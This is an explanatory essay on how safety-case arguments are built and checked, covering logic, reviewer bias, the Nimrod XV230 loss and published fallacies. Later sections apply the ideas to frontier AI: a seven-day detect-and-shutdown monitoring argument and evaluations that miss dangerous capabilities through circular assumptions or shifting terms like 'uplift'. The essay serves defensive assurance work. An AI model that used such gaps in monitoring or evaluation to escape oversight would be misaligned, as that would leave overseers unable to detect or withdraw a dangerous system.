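# How safety-case arguments are built and checked for validity, completeness, soundness and bias

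## What is a safety case, and what makes its argument valid, complete and sound?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to justify the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system may be a nuclear reactor, a railway, a military aircraft or software. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or other independent assessor usually examines it before giving approval. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for arguments of the same form about safety or other critical properties, such as security.

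In British practice, "safe enough" means that an operator has reduced a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so some risk may remain. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace that test to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee.

### Who writes a safety case, and for which decision

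The nuclear industry has the most settled arrangements for safety cases. According to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a licensed operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Separate cases may cover construction, commissioning, operation, modification and decommissioning, and each should make clear which permission the operator is seeking. Besides inspectors, control-room staff need the operating limits, maintenance crews need the inspection requirements, and senior managers need an honest account of the risks they answer for. The regulator puts the operator's own use of the case first. Sujan and colleagues report that Lord Cullen, after his inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, also regarded satisfying the regulator as a secondary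 function of a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe their method for building and judging safety-case arguments in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They make developers responsible for producing a safe system and true, compelling reasons to believe it is safe. Assessors review those reasons and accept or reject the system. Assessors may commission their own analyses, but they do not rebuild the case, so they depend heavily on what the developers chose to include.

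### Where the practice came from

Accidents led to much of Britain's adoption of safety cases. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, and with the revised Act of 1965 the nuclear industry became the first in Britain to adopt safety cases. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988 changed how the industry managed risk, and privatisation then led to the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations of 1994. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard, Defence Standard 00-56, in 1996. Over the same period, British regulators gradually moved from detailed technical rules to setting goals and leaving companies to show that they had met them. This gave engineers more freedom and made the quality of their arguments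 more important.

Safety cases are familiar in air traffic services, but Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require one. Aircraft software developers instead follow a guideline, DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. The excellent safety record of airliners is therefore weak evidence that safety cases work.

AI developers took up the idea more recently. In 2024 the UK government's AI institute, AISI, started a programme of safety case "sketches" for systems more advanced than any that then existed, and noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written something similar into their safety policies. AISI also said that nobody could yet write a full case for such systems. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before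 continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It treated full safety cases as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

Some safety engineers think AI safety cases have lost part of the original method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most of them concern only whether to deploy a finished model, whereas an established safety case begins with the design and lasts until decommissioning. OpenAI's guidelines, published some months later, do cover training. The objection also matters in practice, because an aircraft is fit to fly as a result of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test programme without a crash is only part of the grounds for calling it fit.

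### Why testing alone cannot do the job

Bloomfield and Rushby give figures from aviation, where catastrophic failures are those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The rules require these failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. For a modern airliner, that life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about one in a billion per hour.

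If engineers run the system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, their best prediction is that it has roughly an even chance of getting through another *n* hours. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, they would need about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

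Airliners do win certification, so the engineers must know something else. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets out the arithmetic. Let *p* be the engineers' confidence, expressed as a probability, that the system contains no critical fault, and let *f* be the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

P(survive *n* flights) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

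However large *n* becomes, the result never falls below *p*. An engineer who is 90 per cent confident that the design has no critical faults can be at least 90 per cent confident that no such fault will cause a failure during the whole life of the fleet. That still leaves about one aircraft type in ten with a fault, but testing helps. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone with 95 per cent prior confidence who sees *n* failure-free hours can expect about ten times as many further hours without failure. The first certificate also has to cover only a few aircraft for a few months, and experience in service then supports the next period. Under these conditions, 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

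All of this depends on the prior confidence, which has to come from knowledge of the design, its hazards and how the developers dealt with them. A safety case sets out that knowledge so that others can examine it.

### The parts of the argument: a passenger lift

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case, and a subclaim is a claim that serves as a premise for the one above it. Evidence consists of tests, measurements, inspections and analyses. A lift in an office block makes a case small enough to write out:

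- Top claim: the lift is safe enough to carry passengers in this building.
- Subclaim: the risk of the car falling is acceptably low. The evidence is a load test of the ropes and the emergency brake.
- Subclaim: the risk of the car moving with its doors open is acceptably low. The evidence is a set of results showing that the interlock, a switch that cuts the motor while a door is open, works.
- Subclaim: the risk of the doors crushing somebody is acceptably low. The evidence is a measurement of the closing force and a trial of the door sensor.
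- Side-claim: falling, moving with open doors and crushing are the only hazards, and controlling each one also controls them in combination. The evidence is the record of a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the lift could hurt someone.

A side-claim, which some authors call a warrant, states the condition under which the subclaims establish the claim above them. The one here follows Rushby, who writes "these are the only hazards" into the argument as a premise. Critics may say that an argument over a list of hazards can never be conclusive, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. Stating the premise lets them challenge it directly, and the developers have to support it with evidence about the method of analysis, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked before.

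Arguments about AI systems can have the same structure. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the system would not make conventional attackers more capable, and another is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. These subclaims establish the top claim only if together they cover the whole risk. Each step also needs a written explanation of why the premises support the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues fault this template for attaching evidence directly to the subclaim about novel attacks without explaining how the evidence supports it.

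### Validity, soundness and completeness

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The lift argument is valid because, if the list contains every hazard and each is under control both alone and in combination, the lift must be safe enough.

Replacing the subclaim about open doors with "a technician tested the interlock in March" makes the argument invalid. Every premise could be true and the top claim still false, because the technician may have found that the interlock did not work. More evidence that the test took place would not make the argument valid.

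With the original subclaim restored, the argument is valid again, since the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. But if the load test was done on the lift next door, and this lift's brake is too worn to hold a full car, one of the premises is false and the argument is unsound. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Reviewers can't be certain that a premise about the world is true, so in practice engineers call an argument sound when they judge each premise well enough supported to accept.

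A safety case is complete when its writers have left out no needed premise, hazard or credible doubt. In the last variation of the lift example, the brake has been repaired and the side-claim deleted, and every remaining sentence is true. The case is still incomplete because nobody considered that, in a fire, this lift will answer a call from the burning floor and open its doors there.

Validity and soundness are enough to describe the fire example. Without the side-claim, the argument is invalid because the three subclaims do not guarantee a safe lift. Restoring the side-claim makes the argument valid but unsound, because the list of hazards omits fire. Completeness still deserves its own name because it has to be checked differently. A reviewer can judge a step by reading it and a premise by examining the evidence for it, but the fire hazard is not in the document, so somebody has to look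 for it in the building, in accident records or in the experience of people who run other lifts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a case to be "demonstrably complete" for its purpose, and expects operators to identify hazards through a thorough and systematic process.

### Deductive and inductive steps

In a deductive step, the premises guarantee the conclusion if they are true. In an inductive step they make it likely, or strongly suggest it, and leave room for it to be false. Deleting the side-claim turned the lift argument from a deductive step into an inductive one. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step in a finished case to be deductive, with this form:

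(side-claim AND all the subclaims) IMPLIES the claim above

Rushby defends the rule by arguing that an inductive step leaves a gap. Either a further premise would close the gap, or the step is a fallacy. If the writers know the missing premise, they should state it. If they do not, they cannot tell how much doubt it represents, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw.

The rule does not make the top claim certain. Rushby accepts that, strictly speaking, every safety case is inductive, since its premises depend on fallible tests and human judgement. He wants to confine the uncertainty to the premises, where people can weigh the evidence. This style of reasoning is called natural language deductivism, a name that began as a term of abuse among scholars of everyday argument, who criticised the approach for ignoring the looser ways in which people actually argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the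 name with pride because they see a safety argument as a special kind of argument with more at stake. However, a sentence like "these are the only hazards" is easy to write, and most of the doubt in the case may be about whether it is true, so the rule helps only where reviewers closely question the evidence for it.

### Indefeasibility, and confidence in the process

Rushby takes his standard for how well a premise must be supported from epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge. He illustrates it with a puzzle from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but it is true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

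The same thing can happen with the lift. Suppose the load test was again of the lift next door, but this lift's brake happens to work perfectly. Every premise is true and the argument is, strictly speaking, sound, yet nobody should approve the lift based on it. The standard of indefeasibility rules this out. A claim is indefeasible when it is so well supported that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. To meet this standard, Alice would have had to consider that the clock might be faulty, and the lift's owner would have had to check which lift the test report described.

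Some doubts may remain, as long as the developers have identified them and have good reason to think they would not change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also use indefeasibility to decide when writing and review can stop. But indefeasibility is a judgement about how thoroughly people have searched for objections, called defeaters in this field, and Rushby sees no way to measure this.

According to Barrett and colleagues, confidence in the top claim depends on confidence in the subclaims, reasoning and evidence, and also on the processes the developers used to secure logical validity and counteract bias. They compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, a listener can be 95 per cent confident in the prediction. That figure comes from the forecaster's record and methods. Developers of a new kind of system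 have no comparable record of past safety cases, so readers have to judge the methods directly, including who looked for hazards, who tried to prove the argument wrong and what the developers changed when someone succeeded.

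## How do errors and bias get into a safety case?

The developers who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and by then their employer may have spent years and a lot of money on it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person's wish for a particular conclusion steers their thinking. A person can do this without lying. For example, they may search hard for faults in a test that went badly but immediately accept a test that went well and had the same faults.

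The task itself adds to the pressure, because a regulator or customer normally asks developers to show that a system is safe. The developers therefore write down the conclusion first and then look for support. If they were asked to find out whether the system is safe, "no" would be an acceptable answer, but in a safety case it means redesign, delay or cancellation. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning about "apologetic" safety cases, in which developers who cannot face redesigning a system admit that some part does not quite work as intended and then argue that this is acceptable. The argument may be correct, but they would have looked for one whether or not the flaw was acceptable, so the fact that they found one is little evidence that it is.

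### Biases in writing and reviewing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. It can affect even people who have nothing to gain. An engineer who expects the lift's door interlock to work might test it fifty times with clean, well-aligned doors and never with a worn door track. If the motor once keeps running for half a second after a door opens, she may attribute this to a timing error in the test equipment.

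Overconfidence means being surer than one's record justifies. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that a design has no critical fault, but only 80 per cent of the designs they previously rated that highly turned out to be free of critical faults. The chance of a critical fault is then 20 per cent, four times what they believe, and the error carries into every calculation that starts from their prior confidence. Kelly warns that large, colourful diagrams of an argument can make both their makers and their readers feel confident regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

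Anchoring occurs when people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. A reviewer who would have estimated on her own that a brake fails once in 500 years might read "once in 10,000 years" in the first draft and settle on once in 5,000, believing she has been strict.

Availability bias is the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. A team that has just investigated a passenger's crushed hand will probably think of every way lift doors can close on somebody. It may still miss the danger of a lift opening its doors on a burning floor, because nobody on the team has seen that happen.

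Other people's opinions can also stop an assessor from asking questions. Deference to authority might lead a junior assessor to accept a brake without seeing its load test because the firm that invented the brake has signed the page. In groupthink, members of a close team keep their doubts quiet to preserve agreement. If the chief engineer opens an eight-person meeting by calling the hazard list complete and nobody objects, the minutes will show that all eight agreed, though perhaps only one of them has checked the list.

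A reader of the finished safety case can rarely tell which of these biases affected the writer, or whether the writer was just tired. Accident investigators can find out more because they can question the people involved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a compartment that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before.

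Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

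Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A good record is evidence of safety only if the aircraft and its work stay the same. The 1989 modification had given the Nimrod permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, the RAF was flying the fleet harder from the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

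The writers recorded the fire hazard as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had not properly assessed it and left it marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40 per cent of all hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The Ministry's team then graded H73 as "Tolerable", and nobody dealt with the missing fire suppression. The team's leader, Baber, later said that the risk of an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported.

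Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and criticised individual managers in each:

- BAE Systems staff rushed the work. At handover meetings in 2004 they deliberately did not tell the customer how many hazards remained open.
- The Ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, failed to read the reports carefully and signed them off.
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports.

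The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and cost-cutting at the Ministry, one part of which had a target of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years.

Bias explains only some of this. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway fits confirmation bias and availability bias, since people could remember many successful flights over 30 years and there had been no fire of this kind. But concealing the open hazards was dishonest and signing unread reports was neglect, and better reasoning habits would not have prevented either.

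Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, so he wanted the Ministry to keep safety cases. But he also wanted them renamed "risk cases", because he found that writers across the armed forces tended to argue that equipment was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly complained of auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

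### Fallacies in published safety cases

Investigators read the Nimrod safety case closely because an aircraft had crashed, so it cannot show how common bad arguments are in safety cases generally. In the 2006 paper *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked at cases that had not been selected because of an accident. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow.

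The first case supported a plan by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned a Swiss radioactive waste store that is meant to stay safe for ten million years in a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay. The third was a preliminary argument for managing all of Eurocontrol's airspace as one system. For the two Eurocontrol cases, the researchers read only the nine pages and two pages, respectively, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out claims, reasoning and evidence as a diagram. The Swiss case had 22 pages of text.

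Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty and wrote down why. They then compared notes and agreed on which passages were fallacies. Their final counts were:

| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Opalinus Clay | Whole airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
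| Misleading or ambiguous language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferring the whole from its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving out key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means offering evidence that does not bear on the claim. One claim in the vertical separation case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four premises under it concerned validity. The other three were that the developers had specified various parts of the training, which could also be true of a bad training programme.

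The whole-airspace argument concluded that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but its writers did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. In the Swiss case, the writers let a panel of experts choose which uncertainties to study. Greenwell and colleagues thought the writers should also have listed the scenarios the panel rejected, with reasons, so that readers did not have to take the panel's judgement on trust.

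The first case contained about 15 different mistakes, not 29, because 15 of its 16 "wrong reasons" were repeats of a single inference. The two readers also often disagreed. Their tallies imply that both marked the same passage only about eight times out of 45, partly because one of them soon stopped marking the repeated inference. In the vertical separation case, each found two examples of misleading language, and none matched. Three cases, two of them preliminary, are too few to estimate an error rate for the industry, and the researchers did not try to judge whether the systems were safe. But the study shows that faulty steps can get into serious, published arguments, and that one careful reader will probably miss some of them.

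The researchers then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for people who write or review safety cases. They left out wishful thinking because they thought nobody was likely to state it openly in a safety argument, and they assumed that writers do not set out to deceive. A checklist like this helps a reviewer assess the written reasoning. It would have been less useful against the belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, which made people careless about the hazards, or against the concealment at the handover meetings.

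### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case against safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises her main objections. Writers who presume that the system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence. If they write the case after development has finished, they can no longer influence the design, they come under more pressure to show that the finished system is good enough, and the case may become a paperwork exercise. In her testimony on offshore drilling, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* (MIT Energy Initiative), Leveson uses Nimrod as an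 example of how employees can write elaborate arguments that a system is safe while spending little time making it so.

Leveson's more basic objection is that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none exist, according to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blogger's account of one of her talks. She would rather engineers used it during design to decide what the system must do to be safe. Her objection applies directly to Rushby's side-claim, "these are the only hazards". In her view, people who search for supporting evidence have the wrong goal.

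Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator, accepts the point about confirmation bias. He replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason, and that Leveson pays too little attention to their role. He also disputes her statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, and says he found no source for it. He thinks she relies too heavily on Nimrod. He cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra that found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Wilkinson has a stake in the system he defends, and he grants that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from everything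 else that influences accidents. Appointing someone to challenge a safety case is also not enough, since Nimrod's independent adviser did not read the reports.

Another reply is that safety cases are no worse than the alternatives. Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list discussion of a *New York Times* article, asked why the people who assess civil aircraft do not show the same bias if it is such a serious problem. A later message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies its writer knew that submitted the same evidence for the same equipment under both safety-case and rule-based systems. The writer saw no difference in how assessors treated it. Neither message includes measurements. But if the writers are right, much of the bias Leveson describes would arise wherever a company supplies the evidence for its own product, and replacing the safety case with a list of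 rules would not remove it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, sort objections to safety cases into weak and credible ones. They count the risk of confirmation bias as credible. They reject the claim that developers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, because researchers in the 1990s and around 2000 had already told developers to work on the case throughout a system's life. They are right about what the method requires, but practice can differ. Work on the Nimrod case began more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service, and Hawkins later wrote that developers sometimes still leave the safety case until last.

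Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. If so, the practical aim is to make developers notice contrary evidence early enough to act on it.

### Starting from the ways a system may be unsafe

Hawkins designed his 2025 method with that aim. He thinks the existing notations are good enough but developers need a better way of working, so he has them attack each level of the argument before they build the next. This resembles eliminative argumentation, in which people support a claim by refuting the reasons it might be false. The method has six stages, and he illustrates it with an insulin pump.

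In stage 1 the developers propose one level of the risk argument, which covers only the hazards and how the system controls them. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The developers specify which pump they mean, what counts as routine use and how low each risk must be. They write a subclaim for each of the three hazards in their hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

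In stage 2 the same developers look for serious reasons why the proposal might be wrong. A challenge may contain evidence that a claim is false, or it may leave the claim alone and attack the link between the claim and its support. In stage 3 they choose a response to each challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, add reasons for trusting a particular document or piece of evidence, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor the system in use. The pump example has five challenges:

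- The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory. The developers add an argument about the competence of the engineers who wrote it and the checks they made.
- A user may modify the pump. The developers rebut this with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof.
- Users may not follow the guide. The developers add an argument about training and audits, although some of the evidence will exist only when the pump is in use.
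- The hazard log may be incomplete. The developers defend the way they searched for hazards and also set up a system for users to report new ones.
- Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials. The developers add this hazard to the log and write a fourth subclaim.

In stage 4 the developers carry out these responses before going back to stage 1 to write the next level down. They record every challenge, including those they rebutted, but store the record separately so that readers can follow the main argument. Stage 5 is an independent review, which may take place several times during development. In stage 6 the developers decide when a change to the system or its use requires them to update the case.

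Hawkins has the developers challenge their own work because he thinks leaving all criticism to a later reviewer encourages them to consider only the positive side. But this means that people who want the pump approved also decide which challenges are serious and when they have answered them. The one new hazard in the example came from the record of earlier pumps. Developers of an entirely new kind of system have no such record, so they must rely more on their own imagination, where availability and confirmation bias have the most effect.

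The method also works only if people follow it. If the Nimrod's developers had followed it, they could not have moved on while H73 was still open. But the Ministry's team already had its own safety management plan, and Haddon-Cave found that they had not followed it.

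## How is an argument built so that every step follows?

Hawkins has developers challenge both a claim and the link between it and its support. Many diagrams show that link only as an arrow, and a reviewer has to guess what the writer meant by it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reports that in some early safety cases the arrows showed only how the writers had divided the case into parts, not that the parts together proved anything. Assurance 2.0 is meant to make every link a logical step that a reviewer can accept or reject. It allows developers only a few kinds of step, each of which can go wrong in known ways.

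### The building blocks

Bloomfield and Rushby call these steps blocks, and the claim that a step supports is its parent claim. They started with five blocks. The lift can illustrate all of them, with invented figures:

- Concretion replaces a general claim with a more precise one. "The lift is safe enough" becomes "with up to eight people aboard, the lift will seriously injure someone less than once in a thousand years". The side-claim is that this is what "safe enough" means in this building.
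- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as hazards, components or periods of time. The three subclaims about falling, open doors and crushing came from a decomposition over hazards, and the side-claim was that the list was complete.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. "This lift's brake holds a full car" follows from "the brake on the factory's test rig holds a full car" if the two brakes are alike in every way that matters.
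- Calculation works out a figure from other figures. If the ropes break once in a thousand years, and the brake then fails to catch the car one time in a thousand, the car falls about once in a million years. The side-claim is that the two failures are independent, which would be false if rust in the shaft had weakened both.
- Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured, such as "the brake stopped a fully loaded car in 20 trials out of 20". A substitution then leads from the measurement to the more useful claim that the brake will hold a full car in service.

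An argument typically starts at the top with concretion, then uses substitutions to move from general models of the system to the system itself, and ends in evidence. Decompositions and calculations split it into branches along the way. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) counts a sixth block, the exact defeater, which negates the claim it points to. Developers needed this block because the others could only combine positive claims. It lets them support "the lift is safe" by refuting "the lift is unsafe".

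Small blocks have an advantage over larger templates because a developer can write down the condition under which a single decomposition or substitution is valid, as a side-claim. Users of Goal Structuring Notation can copy "patterns" that cover a whole argument, but Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that it is hard to list the conditions under which such a large argument is valid. The guidance for patterns therefore consists of critical questions for the user to consider.

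Developers can still reuse longer arguments if they build them from blocks. For example, anyone who relies on test results has to show that the testing was sound. Bloomfield and Rushby divide that claim into three subclaims: the testers followed a sound procedure, they tested the actual software, not another version, and they had a sound way of deciding whether each result was correct (an "oracle"). The side-claim is that nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Specialists could write and review this argument once, and other teams could then apply it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a reusable argument a theory. Each team would still have to show that the theory fits its own system, and a mistake in the theory would carry over into every safety case that used it.

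### From single steps to the shape of the graph

The most natural way to read a step is that the side-claim gives permission for the inference:

side-claim IMPLIES (all the subclaims IMPLY the parent claim)

If the list of hazards is complete, then controlling the three hazards makes the lift safe. This is logically equivalent to the earlier form, in which the side-claim is one more premise alongside the subclaims, because both forms are false only when the side-claim and all the subclaims are true and the parent claim is false. The side-claim has its own place on the diagram because Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to look at it separately. They observe that the conditions in side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt.

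Barrett and colleagues explain that an argument with steps of this form needs only two rules of logic. The first is conjunction introduction: if someone has established A and has established B, they can assert "A and B". The second is modus ponens: if someone has established A and knows that A implies B, they can assert B. People rarely misapply either rule.

Harder reasoning takes place outside the argument. For example, engineers might use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that some code satisfies its specification. The safety case then contains that result as a single claim, with the record of the proof as evidence, rather than the proof's hundreds of steps. The safety argument can then treat every claim as either true or false, without analysing its internal structure.

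This makes checking validity very simple. If the claims at the bottom of the diagram are true and every step is a true implication, then every claim above them is true, including the top claim. Only a defect in the diagram can prevent this. The software therefore has to check that the graph is connected, that it has a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption, a separate case or a doubt that the developers have formally accepted. Rushby adds that the argument must not be circular, which a program can also check.

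Bloomfield, Rushby and their partners built these restrictions into a program called Clarissa/ASCE, so that an argument completed within the rules is valid by construction. Early in a project, some steps will have gaps. The 2020 paper suggests that software could give each of these steps a dummy side-claim, "something missing here", with no evidence under it. The developers can then carry on working, and the unsupported side-claim marks the step as unfinished.

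However, "valid" has a narrow meaning here, because each reasoning step itself counts as a premise. Replacing the subclaim about the lift's interlock with "a technician tested the interlock in March" made the lift argument invalid in the ordinary sense, but Clarissa/ASCE would pass the new version. The program treats the step as the premise "if a technician tested the interlock in March, the risk from open doors is acceptably low", and with that premise the conclusion follows. The premise is false, so the argument is unsound, but somebody has to read the step to find out. The program treats every step as sound until a person attaches an objection to it. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly leave soundness to human judgement.

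### Seven days to take an AI system offline

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to an invented extension of the cyber template. The AI system's developer cannot test for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of yet, so the argument relies on noticing a new kind after deployment and withdrawing the system quickly. The parent claim is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI system offline will take at most seven days. Three subclaims support it:

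- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The company revises its safety case within five days.
- The company takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The conclusion does not follow, even though the limits of one, five and one days add up to seven, because a stage may not start as soon as the previous one ends. Suppose an attack begins on a Thursday evening and monitoring detects it on Friday evening. The people who revise the safety case start on Monday morning and finish five days later, on Saturday morning. The company shuts the system down on Sunday morning. Each stage finished within its limit, but the shutdown came nine and a half days after the attack began.

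Barrett and colleagues repair the step by adding a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. Conjunction introduction joins the subclaims and the side-claim, and modus ponens then gives the parent claim. A reviewer can challenge the side-claim by asking whether anybody revises safety cases at weekends, and whether the engineer on duty can switch the system off or must wait for the board to meet. Without the side-claim, those questions have no obvious place in the safety case, and a reviewer who added up the three numbers might never ask them.

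Starting the clock for each stage when the previous one ends would also close the gap. The shutdown subclaim needs rewording in any case. Read literally, the top claim becomes false as soon as the system can help with the new attack, possibly before anyone has detected it. The subclaim presumably means one day after the revised safety case shows that the top claim is false. On the literal reading, there would be no reason to add the three periods together. No check of the argument's form would reveal this problem.

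### Circular reasoning and shifting terms

A program can easily find a circular argument in which claim A supports claim B and claim B supports claim A. Barrett and colleagues give an example that would be much harder to find. A safety case cites an evaluation as evidence that AI systems lack some dangerous ability, but the people who designed the evaluation had assumed that AI systems lack it. For instance, they might have left out the tools a model would need to carry out an attack because they assumed no model could use them. The model then fails to carry out an attack, and the result goes into the safety case. A diagram of the argument shows only a piece of evidence supporting a claim, because the circularity comes from an assumption the evaluators made when they designed the evaluation.

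A term can also change its meaning partway through an argument, a mistake logicians call equivocation. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives an example about a fictional company: banks are beside rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, so the Desert Bank is beside a river. Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, accepts this argument because the same symbol stands for both kinds of bank. Graydon uses the example to distinguish informal fallacies such as equivocation from formal fallacies, which remain visible when meaningless symbols replace the words and are the only kind machines can find.

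Safety cases contain terms whose meaning shifts less obviously than in the Desert Bank example. Barrett and colleagues warn about "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives an attacker. Suppose the evaluators count uplift only when the system enables a beginner to complete an attack, while readers of the claim that the evaluation supports take the word to mean any help at all. A system that halves an expert's working time would pass the evaluation, but the claim would be false.

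Barrett and colleagues' own example may contain a shift of this kind. The claim in another branch of the example is that a new AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage over seven days, because no new type of attack has ever done more than that in the seven days after its detection. The seven days in the shutdown argument include the day that detection takes, so they start earlier, and the historical figure leaves out any damage done before detection. Barrett and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and do not claim that it is strong, but they wrote it to show careful reasoning, which suggests that such a shift is easy to miss.

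People are also poor at some of the reasoning that machines do well. Rushby repeats an example that many university students wrongly accept: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. A theorem prover would reject this argument, but the check on the shape of a graph would miss the error because it treats each sentence as a single unit and ignores the word "flowers" that two of them share. A machine can catch such mistakes only if somebody first translates the contents of the claims into logic.

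### Translating the claims into logic

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, present a method for doing part of this translation in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The method treats each claim as a statement that some object has some property in some environment. In "the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone, and the property is fitness for purpose. Developers enter these parts in a form beside the English sentence. A language model can suggest entries, although the researchers describe that help as limited.

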